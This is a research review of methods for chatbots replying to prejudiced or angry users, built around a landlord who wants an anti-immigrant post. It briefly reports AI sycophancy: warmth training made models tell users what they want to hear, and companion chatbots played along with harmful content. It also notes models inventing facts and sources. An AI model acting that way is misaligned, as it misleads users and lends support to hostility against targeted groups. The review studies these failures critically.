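The researchers expected emotional empathy to be less useful against toxicity because, according to one theory, someone who watches a conflict and sympathises with one party may come to share that party's hostility to the other. A model that answered the landlord message with "I'm furious on your behalf" would be sharing the user's hostility to immigrants.

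Their experiment, which predates ChatGPT, used DExperts, a method that steers a language model as it writes. The model produces a score, *z*, for every possible next token. An "expert" model further trained on acceptable text produces a second score, *z*⁺, and an "anti-expert" further trained on toxic text a third, *z*⁻. The method replaces *z* with *z* + 2(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) and converts the results into probabilities. Tokens that the expert scores higher than the anti-expert does become more likely.

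The original expert was trained on 2.3 million lines of non-toxic online comments, but Lahnala and colleagues used between 7,500 and 30,000 of those lines, chosen by a classifier that detects empathy. The steered model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 unfinished texts. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API. The ranges cover four sample sizes.

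| Expert's training data | Lines | Texts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Explorations | 7,500–30,000 | 9.9–11.9% |
| Original non-toxic comments | 2.3 million | 13.3% |
| Interpretations | 7,500–30,000 | 14.2–16.0% |
| All empathy types together | 7,500–30,000 | 14.7–16.3% |
| Random samples | 7,500–30,000 | 15.6–17.7% |
| Emotional reactions | 7,500–30,000 | 16.4–17.9% |

The best result came from only 7,500 explorations and was about a quarter (3.4 percentage points) lower than the original method's. The paper credits cognitive empathy in general, but interpretations never beat the original data. Emotional reactions did slightly worse than random samples of every size. However, all three types of empathy beat both the random samples and the original data on Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity, the closest of its scores to discriminatory speech.

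This experiment provides little evidence about replies to angry users, because the model was completing other people's sentences, not replying to them. Explorations may also have done better partly because they are often questions, and a question such as "What happened?" contains no insult. In one published example, the steered model turned a remark about a man who sees a woman in a burka into a harmless but muddled question. At most, the results suggest that curious language is safer to use as a training example than sympathetic language, but they do not show that a curious reply makes a hostile person less hostile.

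### Replies to users who abuse a chatbot

*Empathy Is All You Need* (Chin, Molefi and Yi, 2020) reports a laboratory study of how people felt after verbally abusing a voice assistant. Each of the 98 participants directed one assigned type of abuse (insults, threats or swearing) at three assistants in turn. One assistant avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants reported how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt.

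Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathic assistant than with either of the other two assistants. Psychologists associate guilt with reduced aggression, so this is encouraging for de-escalation. But the participants were abusive because the study required it, and they reported their feelings, not their later behaviour. They were also abusing the assistant itself, and someone who insults an assistant and gets a kind answer may feel guilty towards it. The writer of the landlord message is hostile to people outside the conversation.

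Observers may prefer a different reply. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to rate how assistants responded to abuse. Polite refusal scored well with all groups of raters, while the ratings of some other strategies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The crowd workers judged how appropriate a reply was, whereas participants in the laboratory study reported how a reply made them feel.

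Empathy had a small benefit with real users in the Alexa experiment. When the chatbot also changed the subject, users offended again in 43 per cent of conversations after an empathic response and in 47 per cent after a plain one. Li and colleagues say they need more data to confirm the difference. Their empathic script was "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't." The equivalent in the landlord case would be telling the user that the model would write the post if it were allowed to, which sympathises with the request instead of the fear.

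### Compassionate counterspeech

Researchers have also asked models to be compassionate when answering prejudice. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts for writing counterspeech. The first was plain, the second told the model to act as a worker for a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that counters hate speech, and the third added an instruction to be compassionate. The study used 5,003 hateful messages from MT-CONAN, which also includes replies by real NGO workers, and 2,000 cruder messages from Twitter.

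The table gives results for MT-CONAN. Each cell shows the average reply length in words, then the percentage of replies labelled hateful. Piot and Parapar used the classifier MetaHate BERT to label the replies.

| Model | Plain prompt | NGO worker | Compassionate NGO worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 / 2.99 | 89 / 3.00 | 101 / 1.48 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 52 / 0.20 | 106 / 0.17 | 122 / 0.12 |
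| Command R 7B | 65 / 5.61 | 93 / 4.79 | 98 / 2.22 |

Compassionate replies were the longest but the easiest to read. The models' replies still generally required college-level reading ability, whereas the NGO workers' replies averaged 25 words and required about an eighth- or ninth-grade US reading level. For an angry user, their short, simple replies may well be the better example to follow.

The lower hatefulness scores are weak evidence that the replies are better, because Ngueajio and colleagues found that the classifier often flagged replies for restating a prejudice in order to reject it. A compassionate reply may score lower only because it restates less of the accusation.

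Tone was also hard to measure: one classifier rated 99 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's compassionate replies to MT-CONAN positive, while another rated 84 per cent of the same replies neutral. When the researchers read the replies, they found that those expressing admiration often tried to reframe the discussion positively instead of refuting the hateful claim. They doubt that this suits severe hate speech. The NGO workers' replies were generally more neutral, and curiosity was among their most common emotions, unlike in any model's replies. Their curiosity fits the advice to ask a question, but the study did not test any reply on the people who wrote the hateful messages.

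### Helping the user see the event differently

Cognitive reappraisal goes beyond acknowledging a feeling by changing how a person thinks about a situation to change how they feel about it. *SPRI* (2025), a paper on guiding language models with principles suited to each situation, traces the idea to the theory that emotions arise from a person's interpretation of events. It describes RESORT, a 2024 framework of expert-written principles to help models offer reappraisals along six dimensions of that interpretation.

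According to *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), fixed exercises often feel irrelevant to people's circumstances, whereas a language model can acknowledge what a user describes and ask for details. This might make a chatbot suited to helping someone move from anxiety or anger towards a more neutral state.

If the landlord user mentioned a burglary, a model could reply, "You know that someone broke in, but not yet who it was." This takes the burglary seriously but questions blaming a whole group for it. The user might then feel threatened by one unknown burglar instead of every immigrant in town. But this work concerns stress and emotional support, and its methods may not work on someone who is attached to a prejudice.

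Reappraisal also shows that feelings can be hard to separate from claims. A user whose home was burgled has reason to feel unsafe, whatever they believe about immigrants, but another user may feel unsafe only because they believe immigrants are criminals. Telling the second user that their fear makes sense would partly endorse that belief. The draft reply therefore says that feeling unsafe is hard, which is true in either case. Before offering more sympathy, it asks what happened.

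### Can warmth sound like agreement?

The main objection to de-escalation is that a prejudiced user may hear warmth as agreement, while the people under attack get no support. Evidence for the first concern comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which reports that such training also made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for making the example responses warmer included validating the user's feelings and keeping every factual detail unchanged, but this was evidently not enough to keep the trained models reliable.

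*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, played along with harmful content in 45 to 70 per cent of cases and rarely refused or deflected it. The hate scores of the chatbots' messages did not differ significantly from those of their users' messages.

Validating a feeling is distinct enough from agreeing with a belief that researchers can label the two separately. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did so in about 47,000 turns of conversation between people and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. When users expressed inner distress, Character.AI was more likely than the other two to validate their feelings and to agree with their beliefs. This does not show that validation causes agreement, because the conversations came from different groups of users and Character.AI's users create their own characters.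 However, a developer who encourages validation should also check for agreement.

Onlookers do not always admire empathy. In *Evaluations of Empathizers Depend on the Target of Empathy*, Wang and Todd ran seven experiments on how observers judge someone who responds with empathy, with more than 3,000 participants in total according to UC Davis, where both worked. Observers liked and respected the responder more for showing empathy when the person describing a stressful experience worked at a children's hospital, but not when that person was a White supremacist. This matters most for public replies on social media, where members of the targeted group may be reading.

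The usual answer to this objection is that a reply can accept the user's feeling but reject the claim. None of these experiments tests that answer directly. Sun and colleagues included the rule in their prompt, but only as one of several, and they did not measure whether users thought the assistant agreed with them. Chin and colleagues found that empathy reduced anger, but in a setting with no third party whom the reply could neglect. A direct test would show prejudiced users replies that acknowledge the feeling, reject the claim or do both, and then ask those users what they think the model believes. Members of the targeted group could judge the same replies.

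Until someone runs such a test, the effect of separating the two is unknown, but doing so is a sensible precaution. In the landlord reply, it is a reason to keep the sympathy to one short sentence and to put the refusal, which mentions the families, immediately after it.

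## How does a reply bring in facts and history?

Acknowledging the user's fear doesn't answer the accusation in the landlord message. To answer it, the reply needs counter-context, the facts and history that the claim leaves out. Facts are worth including because conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence, as Costello and Pennycook found in *Just the Facts* (2026). But the model has to find facts that are true and relevant to what the user said.

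### What counter-context corrects

The simplest case is a false statistic, such as a user's claim that immigrants commit most of a town's burglaries. If police records contradict it, the reply can give the recorded figure with its area, year and publisher. Accurate claims can also mislead. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that even Barack Obama opposed letting people into the country unchecked. The quotation is real, but it dates from 2005, when Obama was a senator, and in a longer clip he adds that securing the borders alone does not solve immigration management.

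Other claims leave out a cause. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (Mun, Vianna and colleagues, 2023) lists "external factors" among six ways to counter a stereotype. Its example answers the claim that women are shallow by saying that sexism and inequality have sustained this false belief. That reply explains why people believe the stereotype, but the paper's definition also covers explanations of why a group has the trait. These are riskier because they imply that the trait is real. For example, replying that newcomers steal because they are poor would concede that they steal, which nobody has established.

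A user may also present a single case as typical, and the best answer depends on how far they generalise. One counterexample refutes the claim that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. The system in *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) answered that claim by naming Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London. A counterexample does little against "the immigrants made this town unsafe", because the user can agree that some immigrants are harmless and still believe the claim. A rate is more useful here, such as the share of the town's immigrants with a criminal conviction.

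Finally, an old accusation can resurface as a rumour about recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) points out that the claim that Jews control finance has circulated for centuries, so a large body of evidence against it has built up. A rumour about last week's news has no such record, and a model may find nothing to cite.

To test which answers people find convincing, Mun and colleagues showed crowd workers ten stereotypes with six short answers each and asked them to pick the best two. The most popular answers named other qualities of the group, stressed that people in every group vary, gave counterexamples or explained an outside cause. General condemnation was the least popular first choice. However, the workers were choosing as content moderators, and a person who holds the prejudice may choose differently.

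The same researchers found that GPT-4 relied more on condemnation than people did in persuasive comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Condemnation appeared in 56 per cent of GPT-4's replies and 33 per cent of the comments, while counterexamples appeared in 32 per cent of the replies and 44 per cent of the comments. GPT-4 also did the labelling, with only moderate accuracy, and newer models may behave differently.

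### Context in the landlord reply

The landlord message names no town, country or date, so the model cannot yet know the crime figures, the local history or the law. Any number it gave now would be a guess. The context part of the reply should ask for what is missing and explain what the model will look up:

> Which town is it, and when did things change? I can compare the police figures from before and after. If crime did rise, we still couldn't tell from the totals who was responsible. I can also check whether people there accused earlier newcomers of the same thing. I'll check your housing law too, because it may forbid landlords to turn people away because of where they come from.

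The crime comparison needs police records or official statistics for that town, and the historical parallel needs a newspaper archive or a historian's study of earlier migration. The sentence about the law needs the statute or an official guide to it. Once the model has found these sources, it should name them in the reply so the user can check them.

The historical parallel gives the user a reason to doubt the accusation, but it cannot settle the argument, because an accusation that was wrong about one group of newcomers could still be right about another. The user can test the accusation against the figures.

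### From message to sourced reply

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt before the model answers. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) built such a system for counterspeech in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*.

Their system searches with the whole hateful message without first identifying the claim in it. For the landlord message, the search would mix the accusation about crime with the request for a post. FIRE, the system by Nath and colleagues, first uses a small language model to classify the message and write a search query.

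Identifying the claim is harder in a conversation, where a message such as "And what about the schools?" makes no sense alone. Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, tested search methods on 2,015 invented dialogues in five languages, in which experts had linked the replies to supporting passages. Their best method placed a correct passage in its top ten results 46 per cent of the time when the query was only the latest message, and 60 per cent when it also included the earlier conversation.

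A model can find facts for a reply by searching a trusted collection of documents. Damo and colleagues built one with 32,792 documents from the United Nations Digital Library, the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. They avoided the open web because it may contain misinformation. False evidence can easily mislead models. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at recognising misinformation fell from 96 to 64 per cent after one round of fabricated evidence.

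This official collection also has gaps, with 8,040 UN documents for women but 178 for Jews. Its search terms included "immigration and crime", so it may help with general claims about migrants, but it is unlikely to contain burglary figures for a particular town.

**Select passages.** The researchers split the documents into about 3.2 million short paragraphs and compared three search methods. BM25 ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the message, giving more weight to rare words. Sentence-BERT and BGE-M3 convert each text into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. If **h** is the vector for the message and **p** the vector for a paragraph, their similarity is

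(**h** · **p**) / (‖**h**‖ ‖**p**‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The system keeps the three highest-scoring paragraphs. A high score means that a paragraph is about the same subject, not that it answers the claim.

A language model summarises each paragraph in two sentences. It then receives the summaries with an instruction to write a reply of no more than two sentences based on them.

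One test message said that the power to get films banned proved that Jews control Hollywood. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini objected to stereotypes and praised Hollywood's "rich tapestry of talent". With retrieval, it said that the accusation echoed antisemitic propaganda such as *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, but it did not explain that the *Protocols* is a forgery or examine the claim about banned films.

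Damo and colleagues used a classifier to estimate whether the retrieved evidence supported each reply, contradicted it or did neither. For GPT-4o-mini with BGE-M3, the average probabilities were 0.31 for support, 0.04 for contradiction and 0.65 for neither. "Neither" includes harmless remarks as well as unsupported claims, so the low contradiction score does not show that the replies contained no invented claims. The researchers used this check only to evaluate the system, not to correct or reject replies.

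*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) describes a system with a separate component that refines draft replies. Human judges chose its replies as the most effective in 47 per cent of cases, against 32 and 21 per cent for two simpler retrieval systems. The systems differed in other ways too, so the refinement may not explain the whole gap.

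### How much retrieval helps

Damo and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to rate replies to ten messages from MT-CONAN. The replies came from four models, with and without BGE-M3 retrieval, and from the dataset itself. In the table, factuality is scored from 1 to 3, and the last column shows how often a volunteer chose the reply as the best of nine.

| Reply | Factuality | Judged effective | Chosen as best |
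|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.89 | 57% | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 2.41 | 73% | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 | 66% | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval | 2.50 | 76% | 67 |
| Command R 7B | 1.85 | 46% | 7 |
| Command R 7B with retrieval | 2.25 | 66% | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.77 | 42% | 11 |
| Mistral 7B with retrieval | 2.16 | 60% | 24 |
| Reply from MT-CONAN | 1.38 | 18% | 7 |

Retrieval improved every model's ratings for factuality and effectiveness. But the factuality score depends mostly on how many facts a reply contains, and the guidelines' example of a top-scoring reply uses an unsourced statistic about immigrants in the US healthcare workforce. Volunteers rated a reply as effective if they expected it to persuade someone.

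Volunteers who belonged to a targeted group judged fewer replies effective than the other volunteers did. The figures were 43 and 53 per cent without retrieval, and 68 and 71 per cent with it. It is unclear whether they also rated the replies' quality lower, because the two groups' scores are swapped between two tables in the paper.

Other results suggest a smaller benefit. A judge model preferred GPT-4o-mini's replies with retrieval in 4,223 of 5,003 comparisons, but it had been instructed to treat more facts as better. In another test on 80 messages, judge models rated persuasiveness at 4.73 out of 5 with no retrieved passages and 4.75 with three, while conciseness fell from 4.43 to 3.74.

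The researchers also compared their replies with those of three earlier retrieval systems. A judge model preferred the new replies in 92 and 99 per cent of comparisons with two of them, but in only 57 per cent of comparisons with the third, which used news articles and web search. On antisemitic messages, the judge preferred the third system's replies half the time, perhaps because the official collection has few documents about Jews. The systems also used different models and settings, so the results do not show that official documents make better sources than news.

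### Describing the stereotype first

Retrieval gives the model evidence, but the model may still misidentify the claim it needs to answer. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) tried to fix this by describing the stereotype in the prompt. The study used 496 hateful messages in English, with human translations into Italian and Spanish.

The description consists of an "implied statement" and a set of labels. The implied statement puts the prejudice into a simple sentence, such as "immigrants are criminals" for the landlord message. The labels record whether the hatred and the stereotype are explicit, what kind of trait the message attributes to the group, and how far it generalises. A universal claim allows no exceptions, a majority claim is about the group in general, and an essentialist claim treats the trait as inborn or fixed. The landlord message would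 probably count as a majority claim about a moral or criminal threat, so a crime rate would answer it better than a counterexample.

Three native speakers per language rated replies by Ministral, an open model, to 25 messages. Each table cell gives the average effectiveness rating on a scale of 1 to 5, followed by how many times out of 75 a rater preferred the reply.

| Information in the prompt | English | Spanish | Italian |
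|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 3.37 / 6 | 3.08 / 3 | 3.45 / 2 |
| Message and implied statement | 3.09 / 2 | 3.12 / 8 | 3.16 / 0 |
| Message and labels | 4.33 / 25 | 4.19 / 31 | 4.04 / 15 |
| Message, implied statement and labels | 4.40 / 42 | 4.21 / 33 | 4.67 / 58 |

Stating the stereotype did not help by itself, and it lowered the score in English and Italian. Most of the improvement came from the labels, which may be hard to reproduce in a chatbot because human annotators wrote them and a deployed system would have to produce its own.

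The average factuality score in English also rose, from 2.81 to 4.39, but this score counts specific facts, and the researchers gave the model no documents to draw them from. Better direction led the model to make more factual claims from memory, so checking them is more important. The method might work well with retrieval, since a label such as "criminal threat" could guide the search.

### Material from fact-checkers and campaigners

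Martone and colleagues studied how AI could help professionals who answer messages that combine hatred with misinformation. They wrote 108 such messages, each based on a published fact-check, and GPT-4o mini drafted three replies to each. The first reply was based on the fact-checking article and fact-checkers' guidelines, the second on a report and guidelines from NGOs that counter prejudice, and the third on both kinds of material with a combined set of guidelines.

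Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO workers edited the drafts. They left about 40 per cent unchanged, and the NGO workers made changes more often. In the Obama example, a fact-checker added the date and the office Obama held at the time. The fact-checker also removed a closing sentence about immigrants' contributions to society because it did not fit fact-checkers' guidelines.

Thirty-seven crowd workers then rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view. They chose from five options, from "No attempt made" to "Very Good", and higher averages are better.

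| Material | Challenges the factual error | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages agreement | Promotes empathy for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGOs' | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Both | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The combined material did about as well as the better single source on factual errors and empathy, and had the highest average on the other two measures. The paper concludes that the combined material discouraged agreement significantly more than the fact-checkers' material did, but the reported test only shows a significant difference from the NGO material. Raters often disagreed about individual replies (Cohen's kappa was 0.25), so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

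### Invented facts and wrong documents

Models that answer from memory often make things up. Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025), in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to respond to conspiracy theories and found that the models "frequently hallucinate facts, sources, or figures". The models also acknowledged fear too much, and other replies that combine sympathy with facts may have the same problem.

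Retrieval reduces the problem but adds the risk of using the wrong document. Bonaldi and colleagues had the open model Qwen3 8B write replies using different information. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the passages experts chose and for relevance to the user's message.

| Information given to the model | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2.70 | 4.71 |
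| Conversation and retrieved passages | 3.14 | 4.51 |
| Conversation and the experts' passages | 4.12 | 4.54 |

The model scored 4.50 for faithfulness to the passages it had retrieved. It mostly kept to these sources, but they were often not the ones the experts had chosen. In the landlord reply, for example, it could quote accurate crime figures for another town. The score for the conversation alone is harder to interpret, because a statement can be true without appearing in the experts' passages.

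### Excuses, long explanations and repetition

Historical explanations can make a prejudice seem reasonable. If a reply tells the landlord user that people have always feared newcomers, the user may take it as permission to go on fearing them. Mun and colleagues tested whether explanations that cite outside causes were convincing, but not whether they made the prejudice more acceptable.

Nath and colleagues give an example of a reply that concedes too much. Llama 3.1's reply to the claim about Muslims and Western society included the statement that "integration varies across countries", which the researchers argue makes the group's acceptance sound conditional. This is their own reading of one reply, and they did not ask other readers how they understood it.

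Long explanations are a related problem. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* includes a message that uses a sexual insult for women who want abortions. Ministral replied in three sentences when given only the message, but in six when also given the full description of the stereotype. The longer reply covered human rights law, medical risk, sexual violence and poverty. Raters preferred the fuller replies overall, but they were evaluating them as a task, which an angry user would not be doing.

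Unlike the shorter reply, the longer one also repeated a version of the insult. Repeating a false claim to correct it could make the claim more familiar. In the study by Martone and colleagues, fact-checkers deleted "claim" and "false" from the drafts more often than any other words. The researchers attribute this to the model overusing a stock phrase, so it is not evidence that repetition does harm. Neither study measured what readers remembered.

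A cautious reply would state the correct fact first and mention the accusation only as far as the answer requires. The landlord draft does this by offering to compare crime figures without repeating the claim that immigrants made the town unsafe.

### Facts that miss a moral claim

An accurate reply can still fail if the hostility does not depend on a factual error. The clearest evidence comes from the study by Martone and colleagues, in which fact-checkers' material corrected errors well but scored low on empathy.

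Many hateful messages contain little to fact-check. FIRE searches the web only when a message contains misinformation, a stereotype or a conspiracy theory. It does not search when a message denies people's humanity or merely expresses disgust, and these two types make up 2,421 of the 4,784 messages in its dataset. For dehumanising messages, Nath and colleagues recommend a moral argument instead of factual evidence.

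The landlord message makes both kinds of claim. Crime figures can show whether the town became less safe, but they cannot justify denying a home to every immigrant family. If the reply relied on the figures alone, it would imply that a rise in crime could make the exclusion acceptable. The reply therefore has to refuse on the grounds that the families have done nothing wrong, whatever the figures show.

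## What does a multicultural framing add to a reply?

So far, the landlord reply refers to immigrants but includes nothing an immigrant might say. A multicultural framing adds an immigrant's viewpoint alongside the user's. It resembles three other framings: colour-blind framing (the claim that groups do not matter), appeals to common humanity (which stress what everyone shares) and relativism (the view that all opinions are equally valid).

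| Framing | Sentence for the landlord user | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Multicultural | "A family who has just arrived may be as worried about crime as you are, and may also wonder whether the neighbours will accept them." | Newcomers have their own view of the town, which the user has left out. |
| Colour-blind | "It makes no difference where people come from, because every tenant is an individual." | A tenant's origin tells a landlord nothing worth knowing. |
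| Common humanity | "Everyone needs a safe home, and that includes the families you want to keep out." | The families have the same need as the user. |
| Relativist | "Some people would rent to immigrants and others wouldn't, and both views are equally valid." | Excluding them is as defensible as accepting them. |

The relativist sentence fails because it treats the exclusion and the objection to it as equally valid. The multicultural sentence avoids this but does not condemn the exclusion. A user could agree that newcomers worry about their neighbours and still want landlords to turn them away, so the reply still needs its refusal. The colour-blind sentence contradicts the user's reasoning more directly, but it ignores how being an immigrant may matter to the families, for instance if other landlords have already rejected them. The appeal to common humanity is hard to dispute, but the user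 learns little from it.

### What psychologists have found

Leslie, Bono and colleagues (2020), in *On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls*, pooled 296 results from 167 samples on how people's beliefs about diversity relate to their treatment of other groups. They define multiculturalism as acknowledging group differences by learning about, maintaining or valuing them. They distinguish colour-blindness, or ignoring differences, from what they call meritocracy, a belief in treating groups equitably.

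The table gives correlations, which run from -1 to 1. A negative number means that people who hold the belief more strongly tend to show less of the problem. An asterisk marks a result that does not differ significantly from zero.

| Belief | Prejudice | Discrimination | Negative stereotypes | Neutral stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiculturalism | -0.32 | -0.22 | -0.39 | 0.13* |
| Colour-blindness | -0.07 | -0.08* | -0.20 | -0.23 |
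| Equal treatment (meritocracy) | -0.15* | -0.48 | 0.01* | -0.02* |

A second meta-analysis, *The Relationships of Intergroup Ideologies to Ethnic Prejudice* (2019), covered only members of majority groups. It also found that multiculturalism was more closely linked to low prejudice than colour-blindness was, but the link was weaker than the one Leslie and colleagues found. The effect sizes were -0.26 standard deviations for multiculturalism and -0.07 for colour-blindness. The first is equivalent to a correlation of only about -0.13.

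These numbers mostly describe beliefs that people already held, not the effect of reading a message. Only 23 per cent of the studies that Leslie and colleagues pooled were experiments, and people may favour multiculturalism because they are already tolerant. Most of the studies (85 per cent) took place in Western cultures.

Discrimination is the outcome that matters most for the families in the landlord example, and a belief in equal treatment had the strongest link with less discrimination. The existing refusal already argues for equal treatment when it objects to families losing a home over things they have not done. This is a reason to add the multicultural sentence to the refusal rather than replace the equal-treatment argument with it.

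Multicultural messages can also do harm. In some of the studies that Leslie and colleagues review, multiculturalism was associated with less prejudice but more stereotyping. In the pooled results, this was at most true of neutral stereotypes, beliefs that groups differ in ways that are not bad. A reply that praised immigrants for their close families would fit this pattern, since it replaces a hostile generalisation with a friendly one. Leslie and colleagues also cite evidence that multiculturalism can make members of dominant groups feel excluded, and that it can increase bias when people describe it concretely. A list of foreign customs for the user to appreciate might therefore backfire. The sentence in the table is meant to avoid this by mentioning the user's worry as well as the family's.

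Nobody appears to have tested multicultural framing in replies written by a language model. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) surveys how researchers classify counterspeech. The categories include facts, humour, empathy and pointing out hypocrisy, but multicultural framing is not a separate category. The experiment on stereotype descriptions in English, Italian and Spanish varied the information the model had about the prejudice, but not how it presented the group. The idea that this framing would improve a chatbot's replies is so far a guess based on research on people's beliefs.

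### Why one reply does not suit every country

Laws, targets, slurs and views of what counts as hateful differ between countries. As Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity note, free speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries define it as attacks on minorities that incite violence or unrest. A warning of prosecution could therefore be right in one country and false in another. Caste is a common target in India, but a dataset from Europe may never mention it. A filter built on English slurs would miss "kuffar", an Arabic word for unbelievers that researchers treat as a cue for jihadist hate speech. In Multi3Hate, a collection of 300 memes in five languages, annotators from the United States and India agreed on whether a meme was hateful in only 67 per cent of cases.

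The survey lists six multilingual or English counterspeech datasets, which together cover English, French, Italian, Spanish, Basque, Hindi and Bengali. Data for detecting hate speech cover many more languages, including 15 African ones. A developer could therefore train a model to recognise abuse in Swahili but might find no Swahili replies to train it on.

Translation fills some of the gaps. To create CONAN-EUS, a dataset in Basque and Spanish, native speakers corrected machine translations from English. They could make the wording natural, but the hateful messages and the arguments against them still came from the English data.

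### How researchers built a Chinese dataset

The survey lists no Chinese data, although Bennie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PANDA*, had already made the first dataset of Chinese hate speech paired with counterspeech. They started with three open collections of posts that earlier researchers had labelled as offensive, sexist or hateful. They then used Llama 3.1 to score the posts for hatefulness and kept 2,974 of the longer, higher-scoring ones.

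Six language models wrote the replies. In each round, a program added random Chinese words to a draft to vary it, and some of the models wrote new replies from the result. Another model, JudgeLM, scored them. The program usually kept the better replies but occasionally kept a worse one, so that the search did not settle too early on one kind of answer. JudgeLM then compared the four best replies to each post in pairs. Human annotators chose the best of the four and edited it if they wished.

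The annotators reviewed 785 posts and judged 41.3 per cent to be hate speech, 31.0 per cent counterspeech and 27.7 per cent neither. In nearly a third of cases, a model trained on the unchecked pairs would therefore learn to argue with someone who was already objecting to hatred. Bennie and colleagues attribute these errors to poor labels in the original collections, but their own AI filter had also failed to remove the posts.

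All four annotators were women from the Han majority in two provinces, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits whose idea of a good reply the dataset represents. No member of a Chinese ethnic minority judged the replies, so even a dataset in the right language can omit the views of the people under attack.

JudgeLM's preferences were also doubtful. One post mocked a Russian woman teaching English in Shenyang for her grammar and for dating Black men. The annotator replied that a preference about race in relationships is no reason to criticise someone. JudgeLM preferred a reply that ignored the remark about Black men, praised the woman's hard work and credited her with community activities that the post never mentioned.

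Bennie and colleagues conclude that JudgeLM is biased against the replies people prefer, but their statistical test does not establish this. They compared the average rank JudgeLM gave the annotators' choices with 1.5, where 1 is first place. A judge that ranked four replies at random would give an average of 2.5 and fail the same test. JudgeLM's rankings did not match the annotators' preferences, but the two may simply have been unrelated.

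### Giving the model a country

A developer without local data could try to adapt a model by telling it where the user comes from. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2025), in *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, found that this can change what the model recognises as hateful. They asked five open models to classify 4,826 posts. In some runs, the prompt began "Adopt the identity of someone from" a particular country. In others, they translated the posts into that country's official language. The table shows the percentage of hateful posts each model missed.

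| Model | Neither | Country persona | Translation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32.4 | 71.4 | 32.2 | 71.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 17.0 | 30.7 | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 54.1 | 75.1 | 56.3 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek (distilled) | 42.4 | 31.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 |
| Phi 4 mini | 7.7 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

Translation alone hardly changed the miss rates, but the persona more than doubled Llama's. Although DeepSeek and Phi missed fewer hateful posts with a persona, their overall accuracy fell, so they must have flagged more harmless ones. Llama's miss rate also varied by country. It was 92 per cent for North Korea, 60 per cent for the United States and 54 per cent for the United Kingdom, though the British figure comes from only 50 hateful posts.

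Every persona in the experiment had a country, so some of the increase may come from the instruction to play a role. That instruction is also stronger than a stored note about where a user lives. The low agreement between American and Indian annotators suggests that some variation by country would be reasonable. But Piot and colleagues did not ask people in these countries for their judgements, and a model that misses nine in ten hateful posts when it plays a North Korean is probably following a stereotype.

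The researchers reduced the problem by fine-tuning Llama with an extra penalty whenever it classified a post correctly without the persona but wrongly with it. The miss rate fell from 67 to 33 per cent for Afghanistan, one of the four countries used in training, and from 92 to 36 per cent for North Korea, which was not used. It stayed above 65 per cent for Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia. The same aim is sensible for neutralising replies. A model should use the user's country to find the right law and history, not to decide whether contempt for a group is acceptable there.

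### Detoxification in one language, tested in others

Training a model to avoid toxic text in one language may not make it safer in another. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, on 300 non-toxic sentences in a single language. They then had it complete toxic sentences in seven languages and scored the results with Perspective API. Before fine-tuning, the average score was 23 out of 100.

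| Training language | Change in average toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Spanish | -10.4 |
| German | -9.3 |
| Arabic | -2.3 |
| Russian | -0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Beniwal and colleagues suggest that detoxification transfers best between languages with similar scripts and from languages that were common in the model's original training data. They also report better results for Indo-European languages. The results in the table don't fit these patterns well. Hindi gave the worst result even though it is Indo-European. English is common in training data and shares a script with Spanish and German, but it made the output slightly more toxic.

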